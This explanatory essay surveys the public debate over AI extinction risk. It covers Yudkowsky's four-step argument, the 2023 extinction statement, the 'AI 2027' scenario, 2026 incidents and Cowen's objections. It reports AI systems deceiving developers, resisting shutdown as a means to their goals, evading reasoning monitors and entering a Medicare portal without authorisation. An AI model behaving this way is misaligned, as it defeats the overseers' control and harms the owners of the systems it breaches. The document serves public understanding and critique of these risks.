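# The public debate over AI extinction risk in podcasts and popular media

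## What is being argued about, by whom and where

The public debate over AI extinction risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being, how likely that is, and what companies and governments should do about it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would one day take control from people. Within ten years the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report. For most of the time since, only a few academics and bloggers discussed the subject. It reached a general audience in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and much of the argument now takes place in podcasts, public debates, newsletters, books and television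 interviews.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not anyone dies. Speakers and headline writers switch between the two terms as if they meant the same thing. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Those words describe an existential risk and leave open whether humanity would die out.

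Some of the warnings concern harms smaller than extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents (programs that act on their own) might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful, unless safeguards kept up. People would survive such a disaster and could recover from it.

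### Three separate questions

Popular debates tend to mix three questions: whether anyone can build superintelligence soon, whether it would be dangerous, and what people should do about it. Taking a position on one doesn't commit someone to a position on the others, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

Superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea relies on a definition of intelligence that doesn't require consciousness or malice. In a 2018 podcast interview, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris proposed that intelligence is the ability to meet goals flexibly across a range of environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute and the best-known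 advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone, accepted this definition.

Harris and Yudkowsky both thought "human-level AI" was a mirage. Harris pointed out that a phone's calculator already beats every human at arithmetic, so a general AI with that ability built in would be superhuman at arithmetic from its first day, and probably at dozens of other things. At the extreme, Yudkowsky pictured an economy in which humans would matter about as much as chimpanzees do in the present one.

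How soon this could happen depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. "Foom" is slang for the fastest version, in which a single system might go from unremarkable to unstoppable within weeks or even hours. Slower progress could also lead to superintelligence, but it would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes. Amodei says that a form of this feedback, which he calls recursive self-improvement, has been starting across the industry since about summer 2026.

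The central term in the debate about danger is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky told Harris that the word covers a modest version, such as getting an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, and a far more ambitious one, in which the AI does the right thing in general. Harris used the same example to explain why an innocent goal might still cause trouble. A machine that exists to cure Alzheimer's cannot do so if somebody turns it off, so the goal gives it a reason to prevent that. Yudkowsky then quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. One of the main disputes is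 whether the AI systems that companies actually build would behave this way.

The Associated Press report sorts doomsday scenarios into those in which a self-improving AI comes to control people and those in which a rogue state or criminals use AI as a weapon. The second kind does not require an AI that takes control, so a person who finds the first kind absurd may still worry about an engineered disease.

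Some people express their view of the danger as a P(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people's numbers can be compared only if both mean the same thing by "doom" and have the same time period in mind, and often neither person has specified the definition or the period.

Proposals for responding to the risk range from doing nothing to an international ban. Pacing is an intermediate option, meaning coordinated limits on how fast companies develop the most capable systems. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was less specific, saying that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, agrees with Amodei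 that AI is dangerous but considers pacing far too weak a remedy. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports his view that merely slowing down will not avert a doomsday scenario.

### The camps

Risk advocates are people who argue publicly that AI extinction risk is large enough to require action now, whatever probability they give. They include Yudkowsky, who thinks everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence, university scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, and some executives of the companies building the technology.

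Sceptics argue publicly that the risk is negligible, unproven or badly framed, and they do not agree with one another about which.

Sceptical economists mostly ask for a better argument and distrust the proposed remedies. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is the most prominent. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces an episode description with both complaints, that people worried about AI "need to make a more convincing case" and that they are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state against an uncertain danger.

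Sceptical scientists dispute claims about how AI systems work or will work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasts his remark with a finding that nearly half of chief executives feared AI could wipe out humanity within five to ten years.

The remaining camp criticizes talk of extinction risk as hype that flatters AI companies or as a distraction from harms already under way. These critics need not have a view on whether superintelligence is possible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to this position. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself.

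Critics of people who warn about AI risk are the main users of the label "doomer" for them. By September 2026 the word was common enough for a mainstream politics show to use it in a title, *Should We Take the AI Doomers Seriously?* (Saul, 2026). It is also applied to many people who don't expect doom. Amodei, for example, has complained that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" when it talks about risk.

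### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *Statement on AI Risk*, the document that did most to make the subject respectable. The one-sentence statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center gave two reasons for keeping it short. The first was that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion. The second was that the Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people took those risks seriously, so that each of them could see that the others did too.

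The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories by group. The heads of three leading AI companies signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other signatories from the field included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind OpenAI's GPT models, and several professors at Chinese universities. Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the US congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid, signed from outside the field. No leader from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

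The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how the deaths would happen, which is surely why so many people could sign it. People who put the chance of extinction at one percent and people who put it at ninety can both sincerely call it a global priority. Amodei signed, but in his 2026 essay he maintains that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people thought the danger real, which sceptics had often denied, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is or what to do about it.

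### The forums

The form of the arguments depends on where people make them. Most of the famous exchanges took place in long interviews with one guest. Yudkowsky's episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), ran for an hour and 38 minutes, and his conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), ran for an hour and 18. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for four hours. Long interviews give a guest time to define terms and lay out an argument premise by premise, which no other spoken format does.

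The weakness is that only the host can object, and the host is seldom a specialist. Patel did object at length. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI Will Kill Us*, he directs impatient listeners to the part where he and his guest debate his main reasons for doubting doom, which begins after two hours and 35 minutes. More often, the other side gets a separate episode. Bankless later invited the economist Robin Hanson to answer Yudkowsky, and Roberts interviewed Cowen in the same month as Yudkowsky. The guests then don't have to respond to each other, and anyone who hears just one episode hears only one side. The reply can also go off topic, as in Hanson's episode, where the Bankless timings show more than twenty minutes on alien civilisations.

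In a staged debate, the opponents face each other and the audience votes before and after. The best-known example is the Munk Debate of June 2023 in Toronto, where Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The side that gains support wins, even if it is still in the minority. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience backed the motion at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for the opponents after a three-point swing against the motion. Such a vote measures how far a few speakers moved one audience on one evening. It also depends on the wording of the motion. This one gave no probability or date, so a listener who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred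 could reasonably have voted either way.

Written exchanges are slower and usually more exact. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts from James Miller and Carl Shulman, and the collected exchange runs to more than 700 pages. The two also debated the same themes live in June 2011, as Dai and Crowley note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Writers can quote an opponent's actual words and take a week to answer them, which is how the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Amodei's follow-up essay of November 2026 principle by principle, and complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Open letters are also written, but organisers collect signatures for them and nobody has to rebut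 anything.

Short news segments have time to report who is alarmed about AI but little time to explain why. KYMA's *Tech companies sound alarm on AI* (2026), an NBC News item on an Arizona station's website, led with a push by industry leaders to slow the race. Daily news podcasts have similar time constraints. The Economist's *The end of the world is AI?* (2026) shared its episode with items on the revival of oratory and the growing taste for cheese in India. A viewer who would never sit through four hours of Yudkowsky may well encounter the subject as a report that important people are frightened, which makes those people's credibility matter more than their reasoning.

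### Chronology

- **Late 2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI could improve itself very quickly.
- **2018:** Harris interviews Yudkowsky on the podcast Waking Up.
- **20 February 2023:** Bankless releases its interview with Yudkowsky.
- **May 2023:** EconTalk releases its interview with Yudkowsky on the 8th, and one with Cowen the same month.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety releases the one-sentence extinction statement.
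- **22 June 2023:** The Munk Debate takes place in Toronto.
- **April 2025:** The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues publish "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that soon dominates headlines and cable news, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts.

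## The case that AI could kill everyone, as put to general audiences

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known popular form in three podcast interviews in the first half of 2023: on Bankless in February, with Dwarkesh Patel in April and with Russ Roberts on EconTalk in May. His argument is about superintelligence, not the chatbots of the time. When the Bankless hosts asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT, he answered "Zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He argues that training produces aims that nobody chose, and that most such aims make people an obstacle or a raw material. He concludes that a superintelligence would win the conflict that follows, and that humanity would get no second try.

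### The four steps

Companies train an AI by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers little by little until the system scores well on some task, rather than by writing its goals in line by line. Yudkowsky claims that this procedure shapes what a system does during training without settling what it ends up wanting. His main evidence is human evolution, the only known case of an optimising process building a general intelligence. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet for nearly all of history people didn't know that genes existed. They acquired cruder drives instead, such as a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex. Those drives led to more children in the environment where they evolved, but people now satisfy them by eating ice cream and having sex with condoms.

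He doesn't think the difficulty lies in the subtleties of morality. On Bankless he chose a deliberately modest task: copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. Only a powerful AI could do this, since it would have to invent new technology, and he holds that nobody knows how to build one that would make the copy and then stop.

Human evolution is a single example, and AI developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system and retrain it if they dislike the results. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ but expects gradient descent to do worse. He argues that natural selection can pass on only limited information, which favours simple solutions, whereas gradient descent could leave a system with thousands of odd little wants. In an illustration he called a "wild guess", a system trained to predict humans might come to like tiny imitation humans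 that are easier to predict than real ones.

The second step doesn't require an AI to hate people. Even an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill them because, as Yudkowsky told Bankless, "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". He compares the prediction to one about Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict which moves it will make. Similarly, he can't predict what a superintelligence would do with the world, only that it would arrange matter as it prefers and that its most preferred arrangement is unlikely to include living people and farms.

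According to the transcript of a follow-up session with Bankless listeners, a questioner pointed out that humans share the planet with plenty of animals they don't care about, and asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't mostly ignore people too. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison fails because humans are smarter than chickens but not smarter than the evolution that designed chickens. He said people keep chickens because they can't yet build anything better for the purpose, and a superintelligence wouldn't have that limitation. He also takes no comfort in the idea that an AI might care about humanity slightly and spare it a corner of the universe, because he thinks building in a tiny amount of the right kind of care is about as hard as building in the full amount.

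He compares a superintelligence's advantage to that of the stock market. The market is often wrong about next week's Microsoft share price, but an ordinary investor can't reliably guess it better. In the same way, a superintelligence would sometimes be wrong, but all of humanity couldn't reliably do better than it in any kind of thinking. To show how it might win, he describes an AI that learns to write its own successor, tells nobody, and emails orders to laboratories that make DNA and proteins. Someone it has paid mixes the contents of the parcels, which produces microscopic machines made of a diamond-like material. These multiply using air and sunlight until "everybody on earth falls over dead in the same second".

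Yudkowsky offers the diamond bacteria story as a minimum, the sort of plan that someone only as smart as he is could invent, so dismissing the story does not refute his argument. But the argument still has a gap. Chess players start with equal pieces, and an engine that begins without its queen and rooks can lose to a decent amateur. Humans would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. The third step therefore depends on how far and how quickly intelligence alone can make up for a bad starting position, and chess results cannot settle that.

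In the last step of the argument, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect trial and error to save anyone. Sciences usually begin with optimists. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in two months, and much of that progress took about seventy years. Yudkowsky said that people could align AI too if they had fifty years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

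None of this gives a date. Asked how close the dangerous threshold was, he replied: "How the heck would I know?"

### What Patel and Roberts asked

The Bankless hosts admitted that they didn't know enough to disagree with their guest, but Patel had prepared. He says he spent four hours trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. That description is too modest, since he found the weakest point in the first step of the argument.

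Patel objected that language models learn from human writing, so unlike the products of evolution, they ought to start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer doesn't turn into Buffy. Patel preferred the comparison with a child, who is told to be nice and usually becomes nice. Yudkowsky replied that his own parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he learned to comply and give the expected answers without believing them. Patel pointed out that most children do keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky said this is because the religions that survive are the ones that suit human minds, and that a religion designed by aliens would lose far more of its children.

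Patel then argued, more technically, that gradient descent should favour a system that really is nice over one that pretends to be, because the nice system is simpler. The other has to carry the pretence as well as whatever lies beneath it. Yudkowsky replied that developers train a language model to predict everybody on the internet and switch quickly between them, not to be any one person. He said a system that does this well isn't much like a human and may also need to be smarter than the people it imitates. He conceded that this was "not airtight logic".

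Patel and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody understood what went on inside these models. Patel said this was a reason to be wary but not to give up hope, and asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds. Yudkowsky allowed that it might make a good outcome ten times likelier, but described the change as "0% instead of 0%." When Patel suggested that an AI might keep people around as a source of data, Yudkowsky said that any such story becomes less probable with every detail it needs. He treats extinction as the default and survival as an exception that depends on many details. Patel saw no reason to make extinction the default, and I don't think one came up in their four-hour conversation.

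Patel also asked why anyone should call for a halt so early. The day before they recorded, *Time* had published an article in which Yudkowsky demanded a moratorium on large training runs, and Patel worried that warnings about harmless systems would sound like crying wolf. Yudkowsky agreed that the systems of the day were not dangerous. He argued for acting anyway because nobody could predict how capable the next one would be, and because a stop would become harder once businesses depended on the technology. Training methods also keep improving, so even a hard limit on computing power would gain less time if it were imposed after models had become stronger. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years. He hoped a long halt would give scientists time to make humans smarter, which he listed among the "Hail Mary passes".

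The conversation with Roberts went worse. EconTalk told its audience to expect an explanation of "why we should be very, very afraid". One listener, who mostly shared Yudkowsky's fears, called it a "train wreck" in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023*, a thread on the discussion site The Motte. By this account, Roberts opened by asking why AI would kill everybody, and Yudkowsky asked him to explain why it wouldn't, so that he could look for flaws in the reasoning. Roberts had no strong argument to offer, the pattern repeated, and he ended unconvinced. Another sympathiser thought it one of Yudkowsky's better interviews, but admitted in *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that its reception among the show's regular audience was "mixed at best". These are two fans' impressions, but both said the problem was that Yudkowsky relied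 on years of earlier writing that Roberts's listeners hadn't read. Asking a doubter to go first also assumes that extinction is the default, which Patel had questioned.

The Motte listener wanted a five-minute version without jargon. Yudkowsky gave a much shorter one on the podcast Conversations with Coleman, in a discussion with the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to the transcript on Aaronson's blog, Yudkowsky said people will end up with something smarter than humanity that they don't understand and whose preferences they couldn't shape. If it doesn't care about them, he said, "you probably end up dead".

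### The book and its interviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became a New York Times bestseller. The book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, a qualification the title leaves out. It doesn't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

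The argument kept the same four steps, but its starting point changed between Sam Harris's interview with Yudkowsky in 2018 and his interview with Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025. MIRI's contents list for the first interview includes "cognitive uncontainability", "mindcrime" and "inadequate equilibria". For the second, *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) listed ChatGPT, made-up answers and deception by language models, and the harm that existing systems already do. Listeners in 2018 had to imagine the machine, but by 2025 most had a chatbot on their phone, and Yudkowsky and Soares could start from its misbehaviour.

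The book's central image is that companies grow AIs rather than craft them. In *EP 327*, an episode of his interview show, Rutt discussed this idea with Soares, along with a well-known experiment in which Anthropic researchers found the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the chatbot could hardly talk about anything else. The experiment shows that engineers can find and alter some of what a model represents, and Rutt and Soares discussed whether such understanding might improve enough to prevent a catastrophe. Checking whether a system's aims are good would take much more than locating a bridge, and Soares regards goodness as a narrow target. An interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025) centered on a related distinction between an AI's helpful surface behavior and the quite different drives it may have underneath.

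Some of the analogies became more down-to-earth. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that when people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap stood, "we're not trying to kill the ants". Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* treats this remark as the core of the case. The analogy illustrates how AI could kill people out of indifference, but it assumes the gap in power that a sceptic wants proved. A sympathetic commenter in *Foyle's Shortform* wrote that they had never heard Yudkowsky explain the dangers better than in an interview on the show Modern Wisdom. A reply said that some people still can't accept that a machine would end up with preferences of its own.

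Interviewers now spent more time on what to do. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who present a podcast about risk and decisions, had Soares on to defend a complete stop to AI development. Pushkin's *Society Is Betting on AI and the Outcomes Aren't Looking Good* admits that this may seem extreme at a time of low-quality AI content and talk of a financial bubble. Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, was openly sceptical. In American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* he pressed both authors on whether safeguards could work, where to draw a realistic line between risk and progress, and how to weigh the downsides of stopping. On *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a foreign policy podcast, Soares argued that the United States and China should stop superintelligence together. Cass's last question is easy for the authors because almost any sacrifice is justified to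 avoid a death they consider certain. Anyone less certain has to weigh the downsides of stopping against the risk of continuing.

### The same case with dates

Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. It presents the argument as a dated story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any human. By that autumn a successor does the research itself, and staff find evidence that it is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. A Chinese rival is a few months behind, and a small committee must decide whether to continue.

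The story then splits into two endings. If the committee races ahead, the AI gains the government's trust, acquires robots and factories, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. If the committee slows down, researchers replace the deceptive system with one whose reasoning they can read, and people survive, though a very small group holds a great deal of power. As in Yudkowsky's argument, the AI that wins has aims nobody chose and defeats humanity decisively, but the scenario includes a moment when people could still turn back. It also fills the gap in his third step, how an AI inside a computer could overcome humans, by having humans hand over the factories first.

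Nobody can yet say whether the forecast is right, because its most important dates are still ahead. The title year was never the authors' settled expectation. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and he moved it to around 2030 later in 2025. When his group graded the first year of predictions, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. Reality moved closer to the scenario in 2026, at least if Amodei is right that AI has been helping to speed up its own development since the summer. A delay of a year or two would make the title wrong and give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't change the argument.

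### A sizeable chance instead of near-certainty

Many risk advocates find Yudkowsky's argument worrying but not conclusive. Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at about a third in 2023, and Hinton has spoken of 10 to 20 percent. Bengio has argued that even a one percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Even Soares uses this weaker claim when he wants to persuade. On The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he imagined an aeroplane that nobody would board, because its engineers admit it has no landing gear and think they have an 80 percent chance of building some during the flight.

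The difference between the two claims is partly arithmetic. If each of the four steps is 99 percent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 96 percent likely. At 70 percent per step, the conclusion is 24 percent likely, and at 50 percent, about 6 percent. Someone must therefore be nearly certain of every step to be nearly certain of the conclusion, but a person who seriously doubts all four can still arrive at a risk higher than any airline would accept.

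The weaker claim doesn't depend on several things that Yudkowsky defends. It doesn't require training to go wrong nearly every time, so Patel's point about human text can be partly right. It can allow that some alien aims would leave room for people. It doesn't require foom, since a slow loss of control might have the same result, or that the first mistake be fatal, as long as some mistakes can't be undone. It does require that people may build machines able to overpower them, that nobody can yet show such machines would be safe, and that the worst outcome would be permanent. These are still substantial claims. The economist Bryan Caplan, who went through Yudkowsky's premises one at a time, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but still didn't accept his conclusion. Marcus, in the discussion with Yudkowsky, thought extinction unlikely but expected that machines people can't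 reliably control could cause "mayhem".

Claiming only that AI might kill everyone, rather than that it will, means that its benefits must be weighed against the risk. People offered a flight on a plane without landing gear can stay at home, but a patient whose disease AI might cure may be willing to take the risk. Mounk, the political scientist and podcaster, found Soares "too pessimistic" after interviewing him, and a later guest told him that humans who refused technological risk would still be living in caves. But the risks cave-dwellers took could kill only themselves and their neighbours. The weaker claim is easier to defend than the strong one and justifies strong precautions, but a total ban needs a further argument about what those precautions could achieve.

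### The incidents of 2026

Until recently both versions rested mainly on analogies, but in 2026 risk advocates could point to events. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now allows no live internet access during frontier training. Risk advocates predict that AIs will get further than their makers intend, and this one did so at a company with strong reasons to prevent it. Yet OpenAI also noticed the problem, stopped and changed its methods, so at this level of ability it was able to try again after a failure.

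The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers are losing one of their best ways to notice trouble. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for warning signs. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what it reveals when asked to. They also evaded a monitor more often when testers told them to escape from a weak simulated enclosure. Because the models were following instructions, the result is little evidence of whether they would try to escape unprompted. It matters for the later steps of the argument because people can use a second try only if they know the first has failed.

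Zack Korman draws the opposite lesson from another incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues that this was a mundane security failure that calls for better controls, and that extinction talk makes such failures more likely. If people define superintelligence as something that can get past any control, Korman argues, then controls are useless by definition and alignment becomes the only safety measure worth having. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who reasons this way, and concludes that the "doomers" themselves "are the risk".

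Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, also wants attention on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that chatbots are like dogs that can bark but not bite, and that agents are a different matter. He calls the extinction story "complete and absolute nonsense", but in the version he describes, machines come alive, realise that people exploit them and revolt. Yudkowsky's version doesn't depend on machines coming alive or resenting people, so Kaplan's dismissal doesn't address it.

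Korman's criticism is harder to answer. A lab that neglects ordinary security because it expects only alignment to matter would be making a bad mistake, whatever superintelligence turns out to be like. But a program that breaks into a system to finish its task is both a security failure and a small case of instrumental convergence, so his diagnosis of the Medicare breach doesn't rule out the other one. The two diagnoses differ on whether the controls that would have stopped this agent will also stop much more capable ones, which a breach by a present-day agent can't show.

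## Tyler Cowen's objections: no model, too much uncertainty, too much state power

Kaplan and Korman dispute particular steps of the extinction argument, but the economist Tyler Cowen thinks that arguing over the steps is a mistake. He doubts that anybody can foresee the distant effects of a major technology, so he thinks a chain of plausible steps ending in extinction is very weak evidence of what will happen. He set out this view in a March 2023 blog post about existential risk and "the inevitable turn in human history", which the online magazine The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). In later interviews and columns, he also demanded a formal model and warned more sharply about government power.

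### Radical agnosticism

Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". American dominance over much of the world kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology upset their lives. He expects AI to end the technological calm, and in 2023 he thought events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance too.

Cowen argues from the history of earlier technologies. Nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose the press, and he says much the same of fire. He concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right attitude to AI. In his view, every specific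 scenario is unlikely, and extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future".

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civilisation that had killed itself with a technology would have left nobody to judge whether the technology was worth having.

Cowen also explains why clever people talk themselves into worrying. It is easier to destroy than to create, so a story of destruction is easier to tell than an account of how a complicated society would adapt and survive. The longer people reason from scratch, the gloomier they get. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories such as Yudkowsky's microscopic diamond machines. It is a weaker argument against the general worry, because the relative ease of destruction is itself a reason for pessimism.

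People who are agnostic still have to decide what to do, and Cowen expects his readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't possible, because the calm period is ending with or without AI. He thinks we should therefore ask whether we "at least get something for our trouble". In his view, AI offers cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership, so "we should take the plunge". He does not oppose safety research, and has funded some alignment work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

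### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three readings of it.

Perhaps Cowen means that people should assume a very low risk without strong evidence, because things rarely kill all of humanity. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, but nobody would call the ship harmless for that reason. With AI, a sceptic can count a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. A worrier can count about a dozen times when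 a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* from *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Cowen gives no reason to prefer either set of cases.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But the number of possible futures doesn't determine the chance of extinction, because they are not equally likely or equally specific. The aliens might want to study humans, convert them to a religion or buy uranium. Someone who listed a hundred such possibilities could put the chance of death at one percent, then halve it by listing another hundred.

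The last reading is that a risk nobody has proved counts as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question, and who then resisted precautions. He wants a probability instead, and his own estimate is 33 percent. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 5 percent or 1 percent.

This reply doesn't address Cowen's claim that the future would be turbulent even without AI, though Alexander quotes passages from before and after it. Cowen expects AI to cause a great deal of disruption, and his case for going ahead rests on that claim. But a turbulent future without AI would probably leave survivors, as turbulent periods always have, so his comparison favours AI only if extinction is improbable enough. On this point Alexander's criticism is right, because an outcome can be likely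 even if each specific way it could happen is unlikely. A doctor may think every particular cause of death improbable for a 95-year-old patient and still expect the patient to die within ten years.

Cowen also applies his agnosticism selectively. He writes that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, yet he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

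Alexander makes his own mistake near the end when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone with a virus", "AI will kill everyone with heat" and "AI will kill everyone with robots" would each get 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. Alexander criticized counting scenarios for the same fault. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either his 33 percent or a figure near zero, so both he and Cowen need specific arguments about AI.

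### Rivals and the state

Cowen expects the usual remedies to make things worse, so even a substantial risk would not justify them. He warned in 2023 that waiting would leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

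He has since developed both this argument and the complaint about empowering the state that he made on EconTalk in May 2023. In *AI With a Western Soul*, an interview with two former White House officials, Sullivan and Finer (2026), he said that the smartest AI systems are "very western" and called this arguably the greatest soft-power victory in history. A pause that let China catch up would put that at risk. In his Free Press column of 15 March 2026, he accepts that governments will be tempted to put brakes on AI, but warns that America's enemies won't do the same.

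That month he also wrote, in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI might become "the bad guy itself". He had the United States in mind and gave the Vietnam War as an example of what it can do without constraint. He wants fast technical progress, careful military procurement and some of the 1960s anti-war movement's distrust of government.

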